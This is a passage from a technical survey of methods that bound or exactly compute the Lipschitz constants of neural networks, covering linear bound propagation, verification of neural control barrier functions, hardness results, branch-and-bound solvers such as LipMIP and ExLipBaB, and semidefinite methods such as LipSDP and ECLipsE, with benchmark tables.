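The other two combinations give lower bounds in the same way. Any weighted average of the two upper bounds is also an upper bound. Both are linear in t and s, so we can replace s with its linear bounds in terms of the pre-activation and continue propagating.

The chord that Shi and colleagues use is one of these averages. For an unstable ReLU, m = 0 and M = 1. If we give the first limit the weight U/(U − L) and the second the weight −L/(U − L), the terms in s cancel, and the result is U(t − L)/(U − L). Other weights leave a term in s, and replacing s with 0 or 1 to remove it loosens the bound. For L = −1 and U = 2, equal weights give (t + s + 1)/2, which is at most (t + 2)/2. At t = −1 this bound is ½, while the chord is 0. Shi and colleagues remark that a relaxation for products from their earlier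 work on transformers would have been about as loose as RecurJac's.

### Verifying control barrier functions

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, put these pieces together for networks with smooth activations. A control barrier function is a function B of a system's state that serves as a proof of safety. Suppose the state x changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)u, where u is a control input within fixed limits, such as the force of a motor. The function B must be negative at every unsafe state. At every state where B is not negative, some permitted u must satisfy

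∇B(x) · (F(x) + G(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where ∇B is the gradient of B, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which B changes over time. Where B is zero, the inequality says that the controller can prevent B from falling. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 can therefore stay there permanently, and all of those states are safe.

Training can produce a network B that appears to satisfy these conditions, but a proof has to cover every state, and the inequality contains the network's gradient. Vertovec and colleagues compute bounds on this gradient that are linear functions of x:

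1. They put two lines around each activation's slope, as functions of its pre-activation. Multiplying by the weights gives linear bounds on each layer's own Jacobian.
2. Starting at the output, they combine the Jacobians of two neighbouring layers. The bounds for the later layer depend on that layer's pre-activations, so they first rewrite them in terms of the earlier layer's, using the weights and the usual lines around the activation function.
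3. They multiply the two Jacobians with the McCormick inequalities, which gives linear bounds in the earlier pre-activations. They repeat this until they reach the input.

Shi and colleagues' propagation produces a number, which is enough for a Lipschitz bound. The barrier condition multiplies the gradient by F(x) and adds α(B(x)), so gradient bounds that depend on x can cancel with the other terms. Vertovec and colleagues approximate F and G by linear functions with a guaranteed error, apply the McCormick inequalities again, and use the linear bounds on B from ordinary propagation. They only have to check the two ends of the control input's permitted range, because the condition is linear in u. The result is a linear inequality in x that implies the original condition.

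The program checks this inequality on simplices, which are triangles for a system with two state variables and their counterparts in higher dimensions. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at one of the corners, so checking the corners is enough. If the bounds neither prove nor disprove the condition, the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries both halves. The simplices end up smallest where B or the left side of the condition is close to zero.

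Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six systems with two to four state variables, using hyperbolic tangent networks, equal weights in the McCormick inequalities and α(B) = B. It verified the condition on the entire state space in all six. They compared it with dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear inequalities that earlier work on barrier functions had used, on identical networks:

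| Neurons in the hidden layers | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | no result listed |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result listed |

The tests ran on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. The comparison shows a large advantage over dReal, but it does not separate the effect of the gradient lines from that of splitting the region into thousands of parts on a graphics card, because Vertovec and colleagues did not run the same program with plain slope ranges. They also did not compare it with verifiers for ReLU barrier functions, since their networks use a different activation. The number of regions depends heavily on the system. The networks in the first and last rows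 have the same hidden layers, but the proof for the last row needed about 2,000 times as many regions.

Li, Zhong and colleagues report similar speeds on a related problem. They train a Lyapunov function V. If V falls along every path, meaning that ∇V(x) · F(x) is negative, the system settles at a target state. On six test problems with two state variables each, α,β-CROWN with the new slope relaxations took 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal took 114 to 39,265 seconds. For a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables, α,β-CROWN needed about 21 hours and dReal returned no answer. They could not verify the full condition for systems with six state variables, which they attribute to the many multiplications between the gradient and the system's equations that linear bounds approximate poorly.

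Some work on controllers still bounds the network's Jacobian with plain intervals. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) checks a condition under which any two paths of a controlled system approach each other. The condition is a matrix inequality that must hold at every state. The paper replaces it with an inequality for a single matrix whose entries are upper bounds over the whole region, so bounds on each entry of the network's Jacobian are enough. It computes these bounds layer by layer from the slope ranges.

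## Splitting into cases and computing the exact constant

An unstable neuron loosens a Jacobian bound because its slope can be either 0 or 1. We can treat the two slopes as separate cases, bound the Jacobian in each, and keep the larger bound. If we continue until every slope is fixed, and discard the combinations that no input produces, the largest remaining Jacobian norm is the exact Lipschitz constant. With k unstable neurons this can take 2^k cases, and probably no method is fast on every network.

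### Why exact computation is expensive

In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the global constant in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer and no biases. In their proof, the output adds up the hidden neurons, so the Jacobian is a single row. Its entry k is h_k · s, where h_k is column k of W_1 and s is the vector of slopes. Its squared length is

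(h_1 · s)² + (h_2 · s)² + ... + (h_n · s)².

Virmaux and Scaman choose W_1 so that every pattern of slopes occurs for some input. Computing the constant then means finding the vector of zeros and ones that maximises this sum, which is known to be NP-hard.

For the maximum norm, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bounded the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries in networks with one hidden layer by letting every slope vary freely between 0 and 1. They describe the resulting maximisation as similar to Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Zhang and colleagues credit them with a stronger claim, that the problems are equivalent. The similarity also concerns only the bound with free slopes, which can be larger than the Lipschitz constant.

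Jordan and Dimakis proved that even roughly approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard for networks with one output, when distances between inputs are measured in the maximum norm or the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries). Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. Under this assumption, for networks with d inputs and any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c), which is close to d when c is small.

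The proof turns a graph into a network whose Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is the size of the graph's largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. The network has one input per vertex and first clips each input to the range from −1 to 1. It then has one neuron per vertex, which is active only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. Neighbouring vertices can't both have active neurons, so the vertices with active neurons form an independent set. The output weights are chosen so that each active neuron adds at most 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and at some input this sum equals the size of the largest independent set. An algorithm that approximated the Lipschitz constant well would therefore approximate the size of the largest independent set, which is one of the hardest quantities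 to approximate.

These results concern the worst case over all networks, and the proofs use artificial networks. Computing the constant can also be much easier on a small region than on the whole input space. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that a local constant can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time when the radius is small enough.

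### Branch and bound on neurons

Branch and bound tries to avoid most of the 2^k cases:

1. Start with one case that covers the whole region, and compute an upper bound for it.
2. Take the case with the largest bound and choose an unstable neuron in it.
3. Replace the case with two new ones, in which the neuron's slope is 0 and 1, and bound each.
4. Repeat. The largest bound among the current cases is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

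The program splits the case with the largest bound because splitting any other case would leave the overall bound unchanged. Many cases never need splitting because their bounds are already below the final answer.

In the example network, for x from −1 to 1, plain intervals give a bound of 2. The second layer has only one unstable neuron, the third one, with slope s_c. If s_c = 0, the entries of J_2 are −1 and 1, so J_1 = s_b − s_a. If s_c = 1, the entries are 1 and −1, so J_1 = s_a − s_b. Both expressions lie between −1 and 1, even if s_a and s_b vary freely. A single split therefore lowers the interval bound from 2 to 1, the true constant.

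Which neuron we split matters. If we split both first-layer neurons instead, one of the cases has s_a = s_b = 1. In that case, the derivative is the sum of the two entries of J_2, which interval arithmetic still bounds by 2.

Shi and colleagues choose which neurons to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the bound. Suppose a neuron's slope multiplies a derivative t with limits L and U. If t can have either sign, the region between the two chords that bound the product has area ½(U − L)². A split fixes the slope, which closes this gap. They score each neuron by multiplying this area by the neuron's coefficient in the propagated bound, then split the neurons with the highest scores.

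As printed, the formula gives every neuron in the last hidden layer a score of zero, because the derivative there is a constant weight, so L = U. In the example network, it would never rank the third neuron above the others, even though splitting on that neuron brings the interval bound down to 1. This does not affect the paper's own method on this region, because the chords give a bound of 1 without splitting.

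Shi and colleagues' procedure does not always reach the exact constant. When it fixes one neuron's slope, it does not update the other neurons' pre-activation limits, so it can keep combinations of slopes that no input produces. In the example network, with x from −3 to 3 and interval limits, the impossible combination that gives a slope of 2 remains after every split, so the bound stays at 2. On one of Shi and colleagues' small test networks, the search ended well before its time limit with a bound of 12.36, while the exact constant was 12.32. Impossible combinations may explain the difference.

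### LipMIP

An exact method has to check that some input produces the slopes. LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm, does this with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. LipMIP was the first method to compute exact Lipschitz constants of general ReLU networks.

The program contains the input x, every pre-activation and every derivative in the chain rule. Each unstable neuron also gets a variable s for its slope, which must be 0 or 1. If the pre-activation z has limits l and u, the constraints

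l(1 − s) ≤ z ≤ us

make the slope agree with the sign of z. If s = 1, z cannot be negative, and if s = 0, z cannot be positive.

The chain rule multiplies the slope by a derivative t with limits L and U. Four more constraints define the product y:

y ≤ t − L(1 − s) and y ≤ Us

y ≥ t − U(1 − s) and y ≥ Ls.

These are the McCormick inequalities for a slope s between 0 and 1. When s is fractional, they only restrict the product y to a range. They give y = t when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0, so the relaxation is exact at both values. LipMIP encodes the absolute values in the norm in a similar way and gets the bounds it needs from interval propagation in the style of Fast-Lip. A standard solver then maximises the norm.

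LipMIP handles bounded regions with flat sides and supports only norms that linear constraints can describe, such as the maximum norm and the ℓ1 norm, but not the Euclidean norm. It also assumes that the network is in general position, since otherwise the chain rule can produce a norm that is too large.

Jordan and Dimakis tested the exact method on networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, in boxes of radius 0.1. It took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. Letting the slope variables take fractional values cut the time to 0.2 seconds, but the bound was 39% too high. On networks with 10 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, over the whole unit cube, allowing fractional values gave bounds 362% too high, hardly better than Fast-Lip's 388%, so most of the exact method's improvement over Fast-Lip there came from requiring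 whole numbers.

Exact values also allow fair comparisons between training methods. In one experiment on synthetic data, Jordan and Dimakis found that the Lipschitz constant grew during training. A penalty on the squared weights led to a larger constant than no penalty, although one might expect it to reduce the constant. Training on adversarial examples kept the constant lowest.

*MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses mixed-integer programs with quadratic terms instead. Their solutions are lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, and the paper gives conditions under which these bounds are exact.

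### LipBaB and ExLipBaB

LipBaB, by Bhowmick and colleagues, computes exact Lipschitz constants by dividing the input region. When it fixes the sign of a pre-activation, it adds the corresponding inequality to the description of the region. It discards any part that becomes empty, and the remaining parts are polyhedra. LipBaB works for every p-norm, including the Euclidean, maximum and ℓ1 norms, but only for ReLU networks.

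In February 2026, Splittgerber extended LipBaB to all networks built from continuous piecewise linear functions, including leaky ReLUs, max-pooling and GroupSort. In the extended version, ExLipBaB, a split on GroupSort fixes the order of the values in one group instead of the sign of one neuron. A group of two values has two possible orders, and a group of four has 24.

ExLipBaB always splits the first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All layers before that one are linear on the region, so the algorithm can multiply their matrices exactly and write the new inequality directly in terms of the input. After a split, it checks whether the neurons that follow have also become stable. It uses interval arithmetic for the remaining layers, working from the input towards the output.

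On the example network, the calculation runs as follows:

| Neuron split | Range of x | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 to 1 | 3 |
| first | −1 to 0 | 2 |
| first | 0 to 1 | 0 (exact) |
| second | −1 to −0.5 | 0 (exact) |
| second | −0.5 to 0 | 1 |
| third | −0.5 to −0.25 | 1 (exact) |
| third | −0.25 to 0 | 1 (exact) |

After the first split, every activation slope in the right half is known. Both first-layer neurons are active there, so the third neuron's pre-activation is always −0.5. Over successive splits, the overall bound falls from 3 to 2 and then to 1. The last split does not lower it further, but it isolates a region where the network's slope has absolute value 1, which proves that the bound is exact.

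### Exact constants of small trained networks

As a check, Splittgerber ran ExLipBaB on four ReLU networks for which Bhowmick and colleagues had published exact constants. The results agreed to more than 10 decimal places in all three norms tested.

A second test used 20 ReLU networks trained to reproduce the absolute value function, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The average exact constant was 1.15, so the networks had learned about the right steepness, but the average product bound was 3.12. Each exact calculation took about 0.03 seconds.

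The next table covers networks trained on three public data sets. The constants are global and use the Euclidean norm. The GroupSort networks use groups of two. The starting bound is the interval bound before any split. All calculations ran on a desktop computer.

| Data | Neurons in the hidden layers | Activation | Starting bound | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 16, 16 | ReLU | 15.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
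| Abalone | 16, 16 | GroupSort | 8.92 | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine | 12, 12 | ReLU | 4.78 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine | 12, 12 | GroupSort | 11.09 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
| Wine | 24, 24 | ReLU | unclear | unfinished | over 12 h |
| Wine | 24, 24 | GroupSort | 25.3 | 4.23 | 377 s |
| Bike sharing | 20, 16, 8 | ReLU | 20,846 | 10,802 | 10.9 h |
| Bike sharing | 20, 16, 8 | GroupSort | 58,484 | unfinished | over 24 h |

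The paper prints the same starting bound for both ReLU wine networks, which is probably a copying error. For the four GroupSort networks with at most 24 neurons per layer, splitting reduced the starting bound by a factor of up to six when it finished.

Splittgerber suggests that the complexity of the data affects the running time even more than the size of the network does, but the table gives little support for this. Doubling the width of the ReLU wine network raised the time from 37 seconds to more than 12 hours. Neither activation is consistently faster. GroupSort took 17 times as long as ReLU on the abalone data but a fifteenth as long on the smaller wine networks.

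Restricting the region helps. For the larger GroupSort wine network, Splittgerber computed the constant on boxes in which every input runs from −r to r:

| r | Constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |

At r = 1, the constant already equals the global one. Splittgerber expects branch and bound to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless it uses their special structure.

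### Stopping early

Branch and bound gives a sound upper bound at any time, because the current cases always cover the whole region. ExLipBaB also keeps a lower bound, the largest norm found on a region where every slope is fixed. A user can therefore stop once the upper bound is, say, at most 1.1 times the lower bound, knowing that it exceeds the exact constant by at most 10%. For the ReLU wine network, whose computation did not finish, Splittgerber lists 2.62, presumably the upper bound after 12 hours.

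Bhowmick and colleagues start with a lower bound of zero, while Splittgerber starts with the largest norm among sampled Jacobians. For the smaller ReLU wine network, sampling on a grid of five million points took 2.65 seconds and gave a lower bound of 96% of the exact constant. With this starting bound, the algorithm stored far fewer cases but needed just as many splits. For the larger GroupSort wine network, the grid gave only 39% of the exact constant and reduced the number of stored cases by one.

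A better lower bound saves memory but hardly any time, because the algorithm always splits the case with the largest upper bound. It therefore has to split every case whose upper bound exceeds the true constant, whatever the lower bound is. Cases with smaller upper bounds only take up memory, and a good lower bound allows the algorithm to delete them. A lower bound that is already exact can also save time. In the example network, a sample with slope 1 would make the last split unnecessary.

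A solver for LipMIP can also stop early and return a sound upper bound, but this bound may be loose. On a network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, Shi and colleagues obtained a bound of 103 from LipMIP after 1,000 seconds, while the product bound was 33.

### Smooth activations

For a smooth activation, a split narrows the range of slopes but doesn't reduce it to a single value. For tanh(x) − tanh(x + 0.1), with x from 1 to 2, slope ranges alone gave a bound of 0.36. Splitting the interval into two equal parts lowers the bound to 0.27, and splitting it into ten equal parts lowers the bound to about 0.11, still above the true maximum of 0.06. More parts bring the bound as close to the true maximum as we like, but no finite number of splits makes it exact. This is why LipMIP, LipBaB and ExLipBaB are limited to piecewise linear networks.

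GenBaB, published in 2025, extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. In the Jacobian graph of a smooth network, the relevant functions are the curves that give each neuron's slope and the products in the chain rule. Splitting a pre-activation's range lets linear bounds follow its slope curve more closely. It also tightens the bounds on the products, because the better of the two McCormick upper bounds has an error of at most a quarter of the product of the widths of the two factors' ranges. Halving the width of the slope's range therefore halves this maximum error, even if the range of the derivative it multiplies stays the same.

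## Bounds for the Euclidean norm

Methods that bound each entry of the Jacobian separately suit the maximum norm, which is the largest row sum of absolute values and so does not depend on the signs of the entries. The Euclidean norm of a matrix with several rows and columns does depend on them. Let H be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its columns are perpendicular and have length √2, so H stretches every vector by a factor of √2, and ‖H‖₂ = √2. If we only know that no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value, we have to allow for the matrix whose rows are both (1, 1). That matrix maps (1, 1) to (2, 2), so its Euclidean norm is 2. Both matrices have maximum norm 2.

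Dropping the signs of a matrix's entries can increase its Euclidean norm, and the largest possible factor grows with the size of the matrix. An n × n Hadamard matrix has entries of 1 and −1 and perpendicular columns. Its norm is √n, but without the signs it becomes n, and no n × n matrix has a larger relative increase. This is because dropping the signs of a matrix A leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged, and the square root of this sum lies between ‖A‖₂ and √k ‖A‖₂, where k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. For a classifier with 10 outputs, the norm therefore increases by at most a factor of √10, or about 3.2. For a function with one output, such as a margin, it doesn't change.

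Bounding the outputs one at a time does not improve the bound. Luo and colleagues prove that the squared Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a function with several outputs is at most the sum of the squared constants of the individual outputs. Each row of H has length √2, so this rule also gives a bound of √(2 + 2) = 2.

For the small network f(x) = H relu(x), with two inputs, the product bound equals the true constant, √2. The Jacobian has the rows (s₁, s₂) and (s₁, −s₂), so bounding each entry gives 2. This method is more elaborate than the product bound, which is the simplest, but its result here is looser.

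### Converting between norms

For a vector v with n entries, ‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n ‖v‖∞. Applying this to the inputs and outputs of a network with d inputs and m outputs gives

Lip₂(f) ≤ √m Lip∞(f)

Lip∞(f) ≤ √d Lip₂(f).

Neither factor can be smaller in general. A column of m ones has maximum norm 1 and Euclidean norm √m, while a row of d ones has maximum norm d and Euclidean norm √d.

An MNIST classifier has 784 inputs and 10 outputs. Converting a maximum-norm bound to the Euclidean norm multiplies it by 3.2, but converting a Euclidean bound to the maximum norm multiplies it by 28. For a CIFAR classifier, with 3,072 inputs, the second factor is 55. Comparing bounds in the maximum norm therefore puts Euclidean methods at a large disadvantage, even if their original bounds are exact.

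*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gives a general conversion factor of n^(1/p − 1/q) for a p-norm on the outputs and a q-norm on the inputs. The derivation works only if p is at most 2 and q is at least 2. With the maximum norm on both sides, the formula gives a factor of 1, which is wrong for the row of ones.

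### LipSDP

The same paper introduced LipSDP, which bounds the Euclidean constant without computing limits on the Jacobian's entries. It compares two inputs that differ by Δx. For each neuron, let Δz be the resulting difference in the pre-activation and Δh the difference in the activation. If the activation's slope always lies between α and β, then Δh lies between αΔz and βΔz, so

(Δh − αΔz)(Δh − βΔz) ≤ 0.

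For a ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1, and the inequality becomes Δh² ≤ Δh Δz.

The differences in neighbouring layers satisfy Δz_i = W_i Δh_(i-1) exactly, because the biases cancel. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative number λ_r, called a multiplier, and adds them up. To prove that ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for a ReLU network, it is enough to find multipliers for which

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − Σ_r λ_r (Δh_r Δz_r − Δh_r²) ≥ 0

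for all values of Δx and the Δh_r. For any real pair of inputs, the sum over r is not negative, so ‖Δf‖² cannot exceed ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

For H relu(x), we can take ρ = 2 and set both multipliers to 4. The left side becomes

2(Δx₁ − Δh₁)² + 2(Δx₂ − Δh₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore proves the exact constant, √2.

In general, the left side is a quadratic expression in the differences. It is never negative exactly when its symmetric coefficient matrix has no negative eigenvalue. This matrix depends linearly on ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

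LipSDP gains accuracy by treating all the differences together. It uses one number, Δh_r, for neuron r's effect on every output, so opposite signs in the next weight matrix can cancel. However, the original method ignores the biases and the input region, and allows every slope from 0 to 1. For the example network, its bound is 2, the best possible with four free slopes.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. The fastest uses one multiplier per layer, and the next uses one per neuron. The third adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, but it is invalid. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample, a network with two hyperbolic tangent neurons that closely follows a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. The third version accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound on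 that constant.

The error is applying the slope restriction to the difference between two neurons' changes. Suppose one ReLU's pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first change exceeds the second by 0.5, but the activations change by 0 and 1, a difference of −1. The implied slope is −2, although a ReLU's slope is never negative. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) confirms that only the versions without pairs are valid.

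On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than the other methods tested, but the experiment does not show how close it came to the true Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues report that the version with one multiplier per neuron almost matched the true constant, but they did not compute that constant. They compared the bound with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a lower bound. This norm equals the network's Jacobian norm when every activation has slope 1, which may never happen. For example, relu(−relu(x) − 1) is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, although its weights multiply to −1.

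### What LipSDP costs

With one multiplier per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues took 28 seconds to bound a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and 735 seconds to bound one with 3,000. They also bounded a network with 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting its 500 hidden layers into groups of five and multiplying the groups' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much less well than the product bound, despite several faster solvers.

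Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, replaced the large semidefinite program with one small problem per layer. Each layer of the network interacts directly only with its neighbours, so the large matrix inequality is equivalent to a series of smaller ones. Let Λ_i be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers for layer i. Starting from the identity matrix, M_0 = I, the algorithm computes

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_(i-1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i.

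The matrix M_i summarises everything the later layers need to know about the earlier ones. It guarantees that

Δh_iᵀ M_i Δh_i ≤ ‖Δx‖²,

so for inputs a given distance apart, the difference in layer i lies inside an ellipsoid. The final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_n M_(n-1)⁻¹ W_nᵀ.

This split loses nothing if we choose the best multipliers for all layers together. ECLipsE chooses them one layer at a time, looking only at the next weight matrix, so its bound can be looser than LipSDP's. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and calculates it with a formula:

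λ_i = 2 / (the largest eigenvalue of W_i M_(i-1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ).

With this choice, no layer increases the bound by more than a factor of ‖W_i‖₂, so the result never exceeds the product bound.

### Using the input region

Both versions of ECLipsE give global bounds and assume that every slope can fall to 0. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, removed both restrictions. The method, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, bounds the Lipschitz constant on a Euclidean ball around a chosen input. For each layer, it proceeds as follows:

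1. Compute the diagonal entries of W_i M_(i-1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ. Their square roots are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the layer's pre-activations.
2. Multiply each bound by the radius of the ball. Adding the result to the pre-activation at the centre, and subtracting it, gives the limits u_i and l_i.
3. Derive each neuron's slope range from its limits, as Fast-Lip does.
4. Choose the multipliers using these slope ranges, and compute M_i.

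In the example network, with x from −1 to 1, the third neuron's pre-activation is −0.5 at the centre and its Lipschitz bound is 2, so its limits are [−2.5, 1.5]. The fourth neuron's limits are [1.5, 3.5], so its slope is always 1. The network's Lipschitz bound then falls from 2 to 1, the true constant, as the fourth neuron's multiplier grows. CROWN's limits for the same neurons are [−1.5, 1.5] and [1.5, 3]. The matrix inequality works with any sound slope ranges, so a program could use the narrower of the two methods' limits for each neuron.

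If every slope in a layer is fixed, the algorithm merges the weight matrices on either side of that layer. It therefore also returns the correct constant, 0, for the example network with x from 0.1 to 0.9.

The algorithm has three variants. "Acc" uses one multiplier per neuron and "Fast" uses one per layer, and both solve a small semidefinite program for each layer. "CF" uses a formula instead, but has to widen every slope range to include 0. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) had already given a semidefinite bound on local constants for ReLU networks.

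### Tightness and speed on random networks

Xu and Sivaranjani first tested 20 random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer. Each network had five inputs and two outputs, and the local methods used a ball of radius 1. The table shows the results, computed on a laptop, for two networks with 60 neurons per layer. LipSDP uses one multiplier per neuron.

| Method | Region | Bound, 20 layers | Time | Bound, 25 layers | Time |
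|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | global | 2,694 | – | 106,596 | – |
| LipSDP | global | 1.62 | 211 s | 7.95 | 417 s |
| ECLipsE | global | 4.85 | 37 s | 34.2 | 44 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | global | 24.1 | 0.04 s | 270 | 0.05 s |
| Acc | local | 3.83 | 55 s | 0.002 | 36 s |
| Fast | local | 4.69 | 23 s | 26.9 | 34 s |
| CF | local | 22.6 | 0.3 s | 206 | 0.3 s |

Acc gave a tighter bound than LipSDP on 9 of the 20 networks and a looser one on 11, even though Acc's bound only has to hold on a small ball and LipSDP's has to hold for all inputs. On those 11 networks, choosing the multipliers layer by layer loosened the bound more than using local slope ranges tightened it.

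The main advantage of the ECLipsE methods is speed on deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani describe LipSDP's running time as exponential in the number of layers, but semidefinite programs of this kind take polynomial time. In their measurements with 60 neurons per layer, LipSDP's time grew roughly with the cube of the depth, while that of the ECLipsE methods grew about linearly.

A second test used 20 networks with 30 to 70 layers, 60 to 120 neurons per layer and ELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. LipSDP could not process these networks whole within an hour, so Xu and Sivaranjani split them into groups of 10 layers and ran it on three processor cores. Acc used one core and gave tighter bounds on 15 of the 20 networks. On the largest network, Acc took 1,431 seconds and gave a bound of 4,764, while the split version of LipSDP took 1,604 seconds and gave 32,328. CF took 3.4 seconds, but its bound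 was 28 million.

On 12 of the 20 networks, Acc's bound was below 0.01 and could be far smaller than LipSDP's. With 40 layers of 100 neurons, Acc's bound was 0.00005 and LipSDP's was 443, about 8.6 million times larger. Most of this gap is probably because Acc bounds a local Lipschitz constant, while LipSDP bounds the global one. On the other eight networks, the two bounds were within a factor of seven of each other.

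### Shrinking the region

In another experiment, Xu and Sivaranjani compared the local bounds with the norm of the Jacobian at the centre of the ball, which the bounds cannot fall below. They used leaky ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer. For the 30-layer network, the Jacobian norm at the centre was 0.00154 and the product bound was 31 billion.

| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
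| 5 | 1,804,000 | 2,201,000 | 20,620,000 |
| 1 | 938,200 | 1,849,000 | 18,110,000 |
| 0.2 | 84,710 | 660,300 | 11,970,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.00903 | 67,540 | 6,010,000 |
| 0.008 | 0.00211 | 0.00693 | 2,672,000 |
| 0.0016 | 0.00221 | 0.00284 | 1,296,000 |
| 0.00032 | 0.00154 | 0.00154 | 600,800 |

At the smallest radius, the bounds from Acc and Fast equal the Jacobian norm at the centre to the precision shown, so they are essentially exact. The same happened with 5 and 60 layers. A leaky ReLU network is linear on a small enough ball, so a method that handles fixed slopes exactly only has to compute the norm of one matrix. CF's bound stays far too high because the method still allows for slopes of 0.

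Feedback between layers probably causes the drop in Acc's bound from 84,710 to 0.009. Tighter Lipschitz bounds narrow the pre-activation limits, which fixes more slopes and tightens the bounds for the next layer. The bound does not always improve as the ball shrinks. Acc gives 0.00211 at radius 0.008 but 0.00221 at radius 0.0016. A bound for the larger ball also holds for the smaller one inside it, so we can use 0.00211 for both.

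Trained networks gave less dramatic results. One MNIST classifier, which had three hidden layers of 128 neurons and was trained with a penalty on large Jacobians, had a product bound of 236. With a radius of ½, Fast returned the same bound, 59.96, for all 20 test inputs. With a radius of 1/256, the bounds ranged from 5.5 to 9.7. Even ½ is a small distance for an image with 784 pixels, since changing every pixel by 0.018 reaches it.

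### Choosing between the two approaches

In 2020, *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* contrasted Fast-Lip, which uses a local region, with LipSDP, which gives a global bound. That distinction no longer holds, because ECLipsE-Gen-Local, a semidefinite method, also derives its slope ranges from a local region. The main remaining difference is the norm. Linear bound propagation works directly with the row sums of the maximum norm, while semidefinite methods work with the squared lengths of the Euclidean norm. Each loses accuracy when we convert its result to the other norm.

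Xu and Sivaranjani compared 13 algorithms on the smaller networks, but none was a bound-propagation method such as RecurJac or the method of Shi and colleagues. Their experiments therefore do not show how much tighter the semidefinite approach is than bound propagation in the Euclidean norm over the same region. For a function with one output, where signs do not matter, the difference could be small. They also tested only fully connected networks and left convolutional and residual networks to future work, whereas bound propagation already handles both.

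## How tight the bounds are, and where they stop being useful

In 2022, Shi and colleagues compared their linear bounds with five other methods in the maximum norm, on networks with a few dozen to tens of thousands of neurons. More recent comparisons mostly concern the Euclidean norm. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE gave bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments but does not guarantee LipSDP's optimal bound. The same paper describes EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP's semidefinite program as an eigenvalue problem and keeps the optimal bound.

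### Small networks

Shi and colleagues trained small networks on randomly generated data with 10 classes and bounded the Lipschitz constant around a single input. The networks in the first table have 16 inputs and three fully connected layers, and the region around the input is a box of radius 0.1. The time limit was 1,000 seconds for LipMIP and LipSDP and 60 seconds for the splitting methods. LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant, so Shi and colleagues multiplied its results by √16 = 4.

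| Method | 32 neurons per layer | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 24.31 | 33.02 | 49.39 |
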